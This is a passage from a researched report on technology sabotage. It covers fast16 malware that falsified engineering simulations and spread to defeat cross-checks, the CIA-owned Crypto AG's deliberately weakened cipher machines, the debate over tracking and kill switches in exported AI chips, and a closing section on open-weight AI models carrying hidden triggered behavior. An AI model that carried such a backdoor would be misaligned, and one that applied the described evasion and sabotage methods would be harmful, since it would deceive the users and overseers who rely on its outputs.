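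In AUTODYN, the slope depended on which build of the program the engineer used. At the density where LS-DYNA would show 90 percent of the true output, AUTODYN would show about 94 percent under the mildest setting and about 73 percent under the harshest. Symantec also described a method with no slope, which cut the output straight to a tenth. These large errors don't match Antiy's earlier description of changes that often affected only the fifth or sixth significant digit and did harm by adding up.

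Santamarta was more cautious than Antiy about the target. He suspected LS-DYNA but said he had no solid evidence, and he guessed that the malware might distort the curves engineers use to judge how much strain a material can take. Symantec's finding about pressure makes that guess less likely. But Santamarta and Symantec agree on the straight line and on the wait for a fivefold increase, which is good evidence that both read the code correctly.

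### Why a second computer gave the same answer

An engineer who distrusts a result can repeat the calculation on another computer. This is normally a strong check, because separate machines rarely make the same accidental mistake. If each of two machines has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a wrong answer, and their faults are independent, both will be wrong only about once in a million runs, and even then their answers will probably differ.

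fast16 removed the independence. It spread to the neighboring machines, so the second computer applied the same reduction to the same simulation and produced the same false number. The agreement would have made the engineer more confident in the wrong answer. SentinelLABS considered this the reason for combining the driver with code that spreads, since verifying the calculation on a separate system would otherwise have exposed the sabotage.

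The second machine has to differ from the first in some way that matters to the malware. A computer that had never been on the network would have given the correct answer. So would a networked computer with one of the 18 security products that fast16 avoided, if it was uninfected when someone installed the product. Avoiding those products therefore risked exposing the sabotage, unless the attackers knew that few machines at the site had them. A version of LS-DYNA that the rules did not cover would also have worked properly. An engineer who ran both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN on infected machines could have got two wrong answers that did not match.

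Comparing the results with a physical experiment would have been an even better check. Albright believes that Iran's nuclear weapons work continued on a smaller scale after 2003, with computer simulations but no physical tests. If so, its engineers had little to check the simulations against, which made the simulations more important to them and easier to falsify without being noticed.

An engineer might also have noticed the tampering without a second machine, by comparing a simulation's outputs with one another. According to Symantec, the malware changed single output values and left related ones alone, so the results could contradict one another in ways an expert might see. In Symantec's test, the tampered simulation showed the material compressed more than it should have been, even though the malware lowers the reported pressure. An engineer who looked only at the pressure might have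 accepted it.

### How it got in, and whom it reached

No published evidence shows how fast16 reached its first computer. An insider, a contractor's laptop or an earlier intrusion could have delivered it. Nothing shows that it came inside the exported software. The malware consists of separate files that alter LS-DYNA or AUTODYN after installation. As with Siemens, the published analyses give no reason to think that the software's makers took part in the sabotage or knew about it.

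Iran is the most likely target but not the only possible one. Zetter wrote that nuclear experts were certain the malware was aimed at Iran, but Albright, whom she quotes in support, was less definite. He said the timing, the focus on uranium and the access the attackers needed all pointed to Iran, but he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Academic publications show that Iranians used both programs in those years, but so did engineers in many other countries.

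The 2005 dates in the files are also hard to reconcile with American intelligence's 2007 conclusion that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003. If the work had stopped completely, there would have been no such simulations to spoil in 2005. But Israeli and German intelligence believed that Iran had resumed the work by then, and Albright believes that simulations continued. Either view would explain the dates, and whoever wrote fast16 presumably also believed that Iran was running simulations.

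Someone probably used the malware. The NSA would have had little reason to warn its hackers about a driver that existed only in a laboratory. The 101 rules also fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN. A demonstration would not need to cover that many builds, and the range suggests that the attackers followed one or more organizations over several years and learned which software their engineers ran.

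### Whether the engineers noticed

The order of those groups is the only published clue to how the victims reacted. Symantec found that, if the attackers wrote the groups in the order they appear, they added support for an older version of the software after support for a newer one. One explanation is that engineers got strange results, blamed the new version and went back to the old one, and that the attackers found out and extended the malware to cover the old version too.

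If so, the victims noticed a problem without recognizing it as sabotage. They would also have had correct results from the old version for a while, which would have seemed to confirm that the new version was faulty. But the same order could have other explanations. For example, a second team may have used the older version all along, or the attackers may have learned of it late. Symantec called the evidence anecdotal.

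It is also unclear what the engineers would have concluded from the false numbers. According to Zetter, the malware made successful simulations look like failures so that engineers would waste time fixing a sound design. Symantec's published analysis allows that the results may instead have made a failed design look successful or made no sense. Zetter's account draws on interviews with the same researchers and may reflect their best guess, but the test result showing too much compression suggests that the effect was more complicated.

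SentinelLABS warned that errors of this kind could contribute to catastrophic damage if engineers relied on the results to build something. Albright doubted that this happened. He expected that the engineers would have noticed the bad results and lost time, resources and morale as they tried and failed to fix them. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zetter that people in 2005 still mostly trusted computers, so sabotage would not have been an obvious explanation.

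Symantec thought fast16 would likely have delayed a weapons program, and Santamarta thought it likely worked. Both based their judgments on the code. No simulation file from a victim is publicly known, and no one has connected the malware to a particular delay. Stuxnet's effects are also uncertain, but inspectors' counts of disconnected centrifuges provide some evidence of them.

The VirusTotal upload may be another clue, since victims sometimes upload files they find suspicious. Zetter dates the upload to October 2017 and suggests that someone from the Shadow Brokers may have made it. Antiy dates it to 2016, before the leak that named fast16. A 2016 upload would make it more likely that somebody had found the file on a computer in use, but the uploader's identity is not public.

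### Antiy's reading of the disclosure

Antiy praised the quality of SentinelOne's research but called its publication "psychological warfare". It noted that SentinelOne presented the findings in April 2026, when talks over the Middle East had nearly collapsed and the United States and Israel might have gone back to war with Iran. Antiy believed the purpose was to convince Iran and other rivals that American sabotage was older and harder to detect than they knew. It also cited SentinelOne's government contracts and its executives' ties to US agencies, and objected that SentinelOne had said nothing about whether such an operation was legal.

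The date is weak evidence of a motive. The researchers spoke at Black Hat Asia, a security conference, and Zetter explains the timing more simply, reporting that they had been stuck for years until AI tools helped them. Antiy presented no official instruction or other sign that the government had asked for the report. Antiy also has its own quarrel with SentinelOne. By Antiy's account, SentinelOne named it in a critical report in 2023. A SentinelOne researcher had also mocked the label Antiy uses for American hackers.

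Antiy's claim about the effect is better supported. Zetter, who does not share Antiy's politics, also wrote that the revelations remind Iranian engineers that nothing in their program is safe from digital sabotage. A report can have that effect without being intended to. But the report also helps the victims, because any organization that still relies on LS-DYNA or AUTODYN results from those years now knows which simulations to repeat, and that it should repeat them on a computer that was never on the old network.

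## Crypto AG: cipher machines sold with a hidden weakness

The people who wrote fast16 had to get it onto computers their targets had already bought and set up. The CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, could corrupt cipher machines more easily, because from 1970 they secretly owned the company that made them. Crypto AG, near Zug in Switzerland, sold governments machines that scrambled messages so that only the intended recipient could read them. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a joint investigation by the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF, reported that more than 120 countries used the company's equipment between the 1950s and the 2000s. American codebreakers could read the messages of many of them.

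Bugging a cipher machine is sabotage as well as espionage, unlike bugging most products. The machine exists only to keep messages secret, so one that lets an outsider read them has failed while appearing to work.

The evidence comes mainly from two leaked documents, a CIA history completed in 2004 and a German oral history from 2008. The two agencies declined to comment, but American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were real. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services, concludes that the CIA history is authentic, although some of its details about Switzerland are wrong. Swiss intelligence files also confirm the secret ownership and the weakened machines. The evidence for both is therefore very strong, even without an official American admission. The value of what the agencies read is less certain,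 because most claims about it come from people who ran the operation.

### From a handshake to ownership

Boris Hagelin, the company's founder, had made cipher machines for American troops in the Second World War. In 1951, over dinner in Washington, he agreed with the American codebreaker William Friedman to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved. Other customers would get older, weaker models, and the Americans would pay Hagelin for the lost sales. This was closer to a secret export control than to sabotage, because the weaker machines were simply less advanced.

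That changed when electronics replaced mechanical gears and Hagelin needed outside help. In 1967, Crypto AG released its first all-electronic machine, the H-460, whose inner workings the NSA had designed. The company always made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everybody else.

By then Hagelin was nearing 80, and the CIA worried about who would own the company after him. The CIA and the BND bought it for about $5.75 million and, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, owned it equally from June 12, 1970. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the buyers behind shell companies and shares that carried no owner's name. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's role.

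The operation also made money from the customers it sabotaged. Sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975, and the two agencies split the profits.

### How a working machine can leak

The sender and the recipient set their machines to the same secret key. Both machines use that key to generate the same long stream of characters. The sender's machine mixes the stream into the message, and the recipient's machine removes it. The message comes out correctly whenever the two streams match, even if a third party can predict them, so users cannot tell from a correctly decrypted message whether the cipher is secure.

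Suppose a machine uses an 80-bit key, a string of 80 ones and zeros. If every bit is unpredictable, there are 2^80 possible keys, about 1.2 trillion trillion. But suppose the manufacturer has built the machine to choose 40 bits at random and calculate the other 40 from them by a secret rule. The key is still 80 bits long and looks random, but a codebreaker who knows the rule has to try only 2^40 keys, about 1.1 trillion, and can recognize the right one because it produces readable text. At a billion keys a second, that takes about 18 minutes, while trying all 2^80 keys would take about 38 million years.

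In the mid-1960s, NSA analyst Peter Jenks realized that a circuit could seem to produce an endless random stream while repeating itself often enough for the NSA to find the pattern. Repetition weakens the encryption because two messages may be scrambled with the same stretch of the stream. A codebreaker can then subtract one scrambled message from the other, which cancels the stream and leaves a blend of the two original texts that is much easier to untangle.

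According to Miller, rigging the algorithms sometimes cut months of codebreaking to seconds. The weakness was in the mathematics, and the NSA did not program the machines to give away their keys, so an inspector would have found no extra part or suspicious signal. The NSA still had to intercept the messages, usually from radio and later from cables.

### What the Americans read

During the hostage crisis that began in Tehran in 1979, the Carter administration negotiated with Iran through Algeria, and both Iran and Algeria used Crypto machines. Bobby Ray Inman, then director of the NSA, recalled that President Carter often called to ask how Iran's leaders were reacting, and that the agency could answer about 85 percent of the time. During Iran's war with Iraq in the 1980s, American agencies intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages sent on the machines. According to the CIA history, 80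 to 90 percent of Iran's communications were readable.

In April 1986, a bomb killed two American soldiers and a Turkish woman at a disco in West Berlin. President Reagan ordered air strikes on Libya and announced that its embassy in East Berlin had received orders for the bombing and later reported its success. He gave these details to justify the strikes, but they also revealed that the Americans had read Libyan messages. Iran knew that Libya also used Crypto machines and began to worry about its own.

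The Soviet Union and China, the two governments whose messages the United States most wanted to read, never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected its Western ties. The CIA still learned something about them from other countries' messages.

### The engineers who noticed

The company's engineers found the weaknesses several times. In 1977, the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. Peter Frutiger, a Crypto engineer who had made several trips to Damascus to deal with complaints, had apparently fixed the machines without permission. The chief executive fired him, which angered the CIA because it would have preferred to keep him on the payroll so that he stayed quiet.

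In the same year, a former head of research and development at Crypto AG told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. GPDel does not name him. The police asked the army's signals office for help, and it recommended obtaining a suspect machine from abroad. Getting one took until 1982. A year later, the office reported that its trained specialists, even with the machine and a specific accusation to check, could neither prove nor rule out tampering. They did find that the machine's circuits did not match the description in its manual.

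Engineers inside the company had more success. Mengia Caflisch joined in 1978, even though the NSA had warned that she was "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague, Juerg Spoerndli, tested several devices. Spoerndli said they became convinced that they could break one machine's code by comparing just 100 scrambled characters with the original text. Caflisch later designed an algorithm so strong that NSA officials feared they could not read it. The company had built 50 machines with it before executives noticed. The executives sold those machines to banks and put the rigged algorithm back into the rest.

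The chief executive eventually told some of the researchers that the company was not entirely free to do as it wanted. They assumed that the German government was imposing limits, and this partial truth seems to have quieted them. In 1979, the agencies recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, as the company's scientific adviser. He brought in weakened designs, and few engineers would challenge his authority. The agencies wanted weaknesses that ordinary statistical tests would miss and that the company could pass off as human error if anyone found them.

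### The arrest of Hans Bühler

Iran acted on its suspicions in 1992 by arresting Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's best salesmen, during a visit to Tehran. Bühler did not know who owned the company or that its machines were rigged. Iran held him for nine months and released him after Crypto AG agreed to pay $1 million, which the BND secretly provided. The company fired him a few months after his return, and he began telling Swiss journalists what he suspected.

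In 1994, Swiss police questioned Bühler again, along with 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two could report any manipulation, while the others had only heard rumors. The police closed the inquiry in May 1995 without learning who owned the company. But the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993. GPDel found that the service told the police it had no sign of foreign intelligence behind Crypto AG.

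The Baltimore Sun published more of the story in 1995. When the leaked histories appeared 25 years later, Schneier (2020) pointed out in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that the weakened machines had already been reported. The histories added proof of who owned the company and how the operation worked.

### Why governments kept buying

At least half a dozen countries, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia, canceled or suspended their contracts after Bühler's arrest became public. Iran resumed buying almost immediately. Miller calls this astonishing, and there is no published explanation.

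Customers kept buying partly because they had suspicions but no proof, and the company could offer innocent explanations. In 1982, Argentina concluded that its Crypto machines had exposed its messages to Britain during the Falklands War. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and said that the NSA had probably broken an old voice scrambler, but that Argentina's main Crypto product was unbreakable. The Argentines kept buying. They were right to be suspicious, since the CIA history confirms that Washington passed intelligence to Britain, though it does not say what kind.

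The company's Swiss address also attracted buyers that distrusted both Cold War blocs, because they could think of Switzerland as neutral. Crypto AG bribed officials and ran quiet smear campaigns against its competitors. Once a government had installed the machines, replacing them required new equipment and training. Some poorer countries never replaced theirs, even after better encryption became widely available.

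Switching suppliers might not have helped. Former officials told Miller that the CIA secretly bought a second encryption company and supported a third. GPDel reported that another Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure devices to the Swiss government. Customers who could not test a cipher themselves had no way to know whether a rival's machine was safer, so staying with Crypto AG was less foolish than it looks in hindsight.

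### Leaks compared with breakdowns

When Stuxnet broke centrifuges, Iran's engineers had broken machines to investigate and inspectors had disconnected ones to count. A weakened cipher machine produces no such evidence. Messages still arrive intact, so no malfunction prompts the buyer to investigate. This is probably the main reason the Crypto AG operation could last for decades.

The user's best clue that a cipher machine has been weakened is what the other side does with the information. A government that reads its rival's messages gains little unless it acts on them, but acting may reveal that it can read them. Reagan's speech is the clearest example. The government can keep its access longer by using it less, but a saboteur who wants machines to fail does not have that choice.

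Sabotage that leaks information also lets the saboteur check whether it is working. Gus Weiss had no obvious way of knowing how his altered chips performed in Soviet equipment, but the NSA knew that something had changed in Damascus as soon as Syrian messages became unreadable. When a large order of machines for Nigeria produced no intelligence, Crypto AG sent a representative, who found them in a warehouse, still in their packaging.

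Those who exploit a hidden weakness in a product also want it to work well otherwise, so that customers keep using it. The CIA, for example, brought in Motorola to fix unreliable Crypto machines. Users who judge a supplier by its reliability and service may therefore trust a compromised product.

A leak, however, cannot stop a factory or destroy a centrifuge. It does harm only if somebody intercepts the messages, reads them in time and finds a use for them. Repairs cannot always undo that harm, because outsiders still know what they have read after the machine is replaced.

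### Swiss neutrality and the employees

Switzerland also used the weakness. After 1993, its foreign intelligence service collected technical details of the rigged machines so that it could break their codes itself, and it later did so with American consent. GPDel judged this cooperation legal and useful, and Swissinfo reported that a member of the delegation highlighted its value during a hostage affair in Libya. But successive defense ministers were not told about it until 2019. The delegation concluded that Switzerland shared responsibility for what the company did.

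That conclusion is awkward for Switzerland. GPDel observed that Swiss companies benefit abroad from the country's neutral image, which is why a foreign intelligence service might want to hide behind one. Customers cannot easily tell which Swiss companies are independent, so if one is found to be secretly controlled by a foreign service, they have a reason to doubt the rest.

The successor companies were affected first. The Swiss economics ministry suspended their general export licenses, and in June 2020 the government put their applications for individual licenses on hold during a criminal inquiry. GPDel considered the suspension unjustified. Andreas Linde, who had bought the international business in 2018, said he had not known about the CIA's involvement and felt betrayed if the reports were true.

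Whatever their justification for deceiving customers, the owners also put hundreds of employees in a position they had not agreed to. Salesmen and technicians traveled to countries that might treat them as spies, and Bühler's imprisonment showed the danger was real. Some engineers suspected enough to feel partly responsible. Spoerndli had told himself that it might be better for the Americans to know what dictators were doing, but he later called this "a cheap self-excuse".

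Swiss law still allows the country's intelligence service and a foreign service to jointly use a Swiss company to gather information abroad. GPDel wanted ministers to weigh the risks to Switzerland and to the company's employees before any such operation begins, but it did not ask for a ban.

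## Exported AI chips: remote shutdown, tracking and suspected backdoors

Crypto AG's customers could rarely prove that their supplier had weakened its machines. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over a similar suspicion about its H20 AI chip. Nvidia had designed the H20, a less powerful chip, for China to stay within American export controls.

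The regulator offered little evidence. Its statement, quoted by TRT World (2025), referred to "serious security issues" with Nvidia's chips and recalled that US lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature, but it named no expert and described no test. According to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator told Nvidia to explain itself and submit proof, so the company had to try to show that its chips had no such functions.

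Nvidia published no test results either. In a statement carried by Fortune (2025), it denied that its chips have backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control" them. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then wrote *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which recommends independent validation as a general principle but cites no outside examination of the H20.

China's accusation and Nvidia's denial both come from interested parties. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no 'kill switches and backdoors'* reports that Washington restricted H20 sales in April, and that Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion before it announced in July that sales would resume. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

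The tracking claim was the more plausible half of the accusation. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* describes a start-up that programmed an Nvidia H100 to exchange signals with Google data centers and located the chip to within 500 kilometers. But the start-up had to add software to do this, so the demonstration is not evidence of a hidden tracker. Neither side pointed to a comparable demonstration of remote shutdown.

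### Location from signal delay

The start-up's method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. If *t* is the round-trip time and *c* is the speed of light, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark satisfies

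*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a valid answer from a chip in 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 300,000 kilometers per second, and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. It can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, because an answer from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. In practice the limit is tighter, since light in optical fiber moves at about two-thirds of that speed and cables rarely run straight.

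A smuggler can make a chip in Shanghai appear farther from the landmark in Singapore than it is, but not closer, because they can only add delay to the signal. Passing the message through a relay in Malaysia would not help, since the signal would still have to travel to Shanghai and back. To fake a closer location, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a machine near the landmark.

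With several landmarks, the operator can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap. Estimating the chip's exact position is less secure than ruling places out, because the estimate treats each delay as a measure of distance, and a smuggler can shift it by adding delay to some of the responses. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell two neighboring data centers apart. A signal in fiber covers 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a brief delay in a router can make the estimate less accurate.

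The method also cannot identify the chip's user. A chip in Malaysia could respond correctly while a company in Beijing rented it over the internet. If someone smuggles the chip to a site with no internet connection, it cannot respond. The seller then knows that something is wrong but not where the chip is, and the chip keeps working.

### How a remote lock would differ

A location check only requires the chip to respond to a query, whereas a lock requires some part of the chip, or of the low-level software that runs it, to be able to stop the chip from working normally. Sharma (2026) explains in *'Kill switch'* that manufacturers usually build such locks through software, firmware or licensing. A locked chip might not start, or it might block certain workloads or run in a restricted mode.

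A maker could build the lock so that the chip shuts down on command, or so that it runs only with a license that expires unless the maker renews it.

| Mechanism | What the chip does | If the buyer cuts it off from the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Answers a landmark | It keeps working, and the seller sees only silence |
| Shutdown command | Stops when a valid order arrives | It keeps working, because no order can reach it |
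| Expiring license | Stops unless the maker renews its permission | It stops when the license runs out |

An expiring license is much harder to evade than a shutdown command, but more dangerous for honest users. If the maker's licensing server failed for long enough, or an attacker took it over, every chip that depended on it could stop. A shutdown command creates a similar danger if someone steals the key that authorizes it.

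A maker may also be able to disable a product that has no kill switch. Kellerman cites reporting on the F-35 fighter, which apparently has no such switch but depends on American maintenance, software updates and intelligence data, all of which Washington could withhold. AI chips also depend on their maker's software, and customers who cannot inspect the updates they install are trusting the maker not to add a lock later. Chinese buyers could still worry about this even if Nvidia's denial is accurate.

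### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has been considering a law on tracking since May 2025. The original bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification mechanisms on advanced chips for export. A House committee approved a broader version on March 26, 2026. Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, mostly for the equivalent of ten more employees. The estimate excludes chipmakers' spending on the mechanisms.

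Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a detailed chip security requirement in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would require the Secretary of Commerce to report to Congress within 210 days and issue a final rule within a year. Exported AI chips would then need a "chip security mechanism" that could reliably verify whether anyone had illegally diverted them. Options include measuring signal delay, periodic inspections at the buyer's site, and statements from a trusted company that it still controls all its chips. The requirements could vary by region and buyer.

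Nothing in the amendment may be read as directing the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing ties a device's operation to its location). This does not forbid kill switches, and the amendment leaves the Secretary's other export-control powers intact. It also lets the Secretary consider stronger mechanisms two years after the law takes effect. A foreign buyer could reasonably see the amendment as some protection but not a guarantee.

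By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed on December 3 to include it in the final defense bill. Her unnamed sources said it had changed little, so the final text probably resembles the earlier versions. Congress still had to vote on the whole defense bill.

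### The arguments over tracking

Supporters say the government cannot stop smuggling by inspecting shipments. Kellerman cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, enough for 10 percent of the country's capacity to train AI models. Other estimates go as high as 40 percent. This uncertainty about how many chips have gone missing is itself an argument for tracking them.

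The semiconductor industry mainly objected that the technology might not work. In March 2026 its American trade association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

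The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, argues that the industry has created a trap by opposing deployment until someone has tested the technology at global scale. This is a fair complaint about worldwide testing, but it doesn't address the narrower worry that a determined smuggler could extract a chip's key. A prototype running on a cooperative owner's chip does not test for that.

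Nvidia's own actions have since weakened the industry's case. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that can verify where a customer's chips are. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips to use the tool. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia had given no start date, and that the tool relies on signed reports that work only on the company's two newest generations of chips. The tool would therefore miss older chips that have been smuggled.

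The company's objection to kill switches is stronger. Reber compared one to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He also cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. A kill switch that the US government could use would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to shut down American data centers. But this argument has much less force against a disclosed location check that cannot stop the chip.

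The distinction between tracking and remote shutdown may matter less to Beijing. A record of where every advanced chip is and who uses it would be valuable to a rival's intelligence services even if nobody could switch the chips off. Huizenga's amendment would allow the Secretary to keep such a record. Kellerman argues that combining tracking with remote disablement would also shift a great deal of power from American allies to Washington.

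### Equipment that stopped abroad

Manufacturers and dealers have already disabled other kinds of equipment remotely. In 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, and sent some of it to Chechnya. The machines would not start there because someone had locked them remotely. CNN's source, an unnamed Ukrainian businessman, thought the thieves could still sell the machines for parts.

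In November 2024, customers in the United States and several other countries found that their solar inverters made by Deye, a Chinese company, had stopped working. The screens displayed a message that the inverter was not permitted there. An American company, Sol-Ark, had the exclusive right to sell Deye's inverters in the United States, and the disabled units had come from other sellers. Deye attributed the shutdown to an automatic authorization check.

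This looks like a commercial dispute, and nothing suggests that the Chinese government ordered it. But because of an agreement between two companies, homeowners lost the use of equipment they had bought. The seller of an exported product can have a way to lock it that the final buyer may not discover until it is used.

There is no such precedent for AI chips so far. As of November 2026, Sharma knew of no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel had acknowledged remotely disabling a customer's chips over an export violation.

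An export-control order appears to have led to the shutdown of two AI models. According to Silicon Sands News (2026), the US Commerce Department issued a directive in June 2026 that restricted foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it complied by suspending both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after an outage of 18 days. This account is secondhand and comes from an investor newsletter.

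The shutdown did not require a kill switch because customers used Fable 5 on computers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. A buyer that keeps a chip in its own building is much better protected against such an order than one that rents access.

### Megaspeed and the November 2026 rules

Chinese companies obtain restricted chips by smuggling them and by renting them in other countries. Allegations about Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore, involve both practices. Its sister company in Malaysia bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026, according to trade records cited by Swan, Haberman and colleagues in *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot*. Megaspeed rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Renting out chips in Southeast Asia was often legal at the time.

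American investigators suspect that some of the chips also went to China illegally. In late 2024 a Commerce Department official visited the company's Malaysian data center and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, as if it were on its way in or out. Unopened boxes are suspicious but could also mean that a new site was behind schedule. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have continued elsewhere.

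People briefed on the surveillance told Swan and colleagues that US intelligence agencies had also concluded that a senior Megaspeed executive was passing information to Beijing. Sanger, Mickle and colleagues wrote in *How the Nvidia spy scandal revealed the AI arms race* that she bought large quantities of chips while in contact with the Ministry of State Security, China's top intelligence agency. If that is right, the ministry had a source inside a major buyer. The published reports do not establish that the ministry directed the purchases, the way the KGB directed Line X. Swan and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how she had come to gather information for Beijing, what she passed on or how valuable it was.

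Those involved dispute much of this. The Chinese embassy in Washington spoke of "groundless smears and slanders", and a foreign ministry spokesman called the espionage allegations unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Megaspeed said it had hired outside lawyers to investigate and would cooperate with the US government. The executive did not respond to requests for comment.

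Nvidia said it had looked into the smuggling claims and debunked them. That is hard to reconcile with a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, reported by Global News, that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Swan and colleagues found that Megaspeed and its affiliates kept buying Nvidia products in 2026, often through intermediaries, so the list may have stopped only direct sales.

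In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department issued new rules that took effect immediately. Data centers abroad that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and certain other countries must identify their end users, which a location check cannot do. Exporters also face additional licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. China's foreign ministry called the rules economic coercion and said they would disrupt supply chains. An American reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that he supported the aim but worried about "vilifying an entire region", since honest customers who had already passed screening would have to repeat it.

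### Whether smuggling routes allow tampering

A saboteur today would have some of the advantages that the CIA had over Line X in 1982. Chinese companies' demand for Nvidia's best chips is public knowledge, whereas the CIA needed Vetrov's documents to learn what Soviet collectors wanted. The chips pass through resellers and shell companies, and a buyer who got them illegally cannot send them to the maker for inspection. American agencies reportedly knew a good deal about Megaspeed while it was still buying.

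US authorities may have had physical access to other shipments too. The press reported in August 2025 that they had hidden trackers in some AI chip shipments, in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. Someone who can open a server to add a tracker could also add something harmful. But the trackers reportedly helped officials build cases against smugglers, and officials who want evidence for a trial have reason to leave the goods otherwise unchanged.

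The saboteur would also face problems that the CIA did not. Line X often wanted a single machine or a few samples, so a buyer had little to compare them with. A smuggler may deliver hundreds of identical servers, and engineers who run the same calculation on all of them will notice if a few give different answers. Altering every server would prevent this mismatch but require far more access. Changing the circuits of a finished chip is also very difficult, so a saboteur who intercepts a shipment would more likely alter other parts of the server or the software.

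A Chinese company that rents chips in a data center can't inspect the hardware, which makes tampering easier to hide. But the data center may rent the same machines to a Malaysian hospital or a Japanese carmaker the following week. A saboteur would need a trigger that activated only against the intended victim, as Stuxnet's did at Natanz, or would risk harming customers of an American company in a friendly country.

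Discovery of sabotage would also harm the United States more than it would have in 1982. The Soviets could not easily complain about faulty goods they had stolen. Chinese regulators have already accused Nvidia in public, and one altered server would give them the proof they lacked in the H20 dispute. Nvidia's customers around the world buy the same products and would then have reason to doubt theirs.

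The published accounts of the H20 dispute, Megaspeed and the hidden trackers describe no smuggled chip that someone altered to fail, give wrong results or leak data. The trackers are the closest reported case, and the reports about them rely on unnamed sources. Some smuggling routes would probably give a well-informed agency the opportunity to tamper with chips, but there is no good reason yet to believe that any agency has used that opportunity for sabotage.

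## AI models released with hidden behavior

A company can use an AI model without sending its data abroad by downloading the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training (usually billions of them), and running it on its own computers. Models published this way are called open-weight, and many popular ones are Chinese. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, found that American companies already use these Chinese models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Here the United States is the importer, and American buyers have to ask whether the product has been secretly sabotaged, as Soviet and Iranian buyers had to ask about Western equipment.

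A downloaded model is in some ways more like a machine than like ordinary software. A reviewer can follow a program's source code line by line, but a model's behavior depends on numerical weights that training adjusts until the outputs match examples, and no single weight stands for a rule. The owner can run the model and measure its answers, as an engineer might run a pump at different speeds, but can't read the weights to find out what it will do with an input nobody has tried.

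Trying every input is also impossible. Suppose a hidden behavior starts only when three particular words appear in a row. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possible three-word phrases, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 4,000 years.

Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, compared a model's weights to the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA designed and the US standards agency approved in 2006. The constants looked harmless, but anyone who knew a secret number linking two of them could predict the generator's output. As with Crypto AG's machines, the weakness was in the mathematics. Kaplan acknowledged that nobody has definitively confirmed that the NSA intended the weakness. The comparison is fair, though Kaplan has an interest in making it because his company sells software that monitors AI systems for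 this kind of danger.

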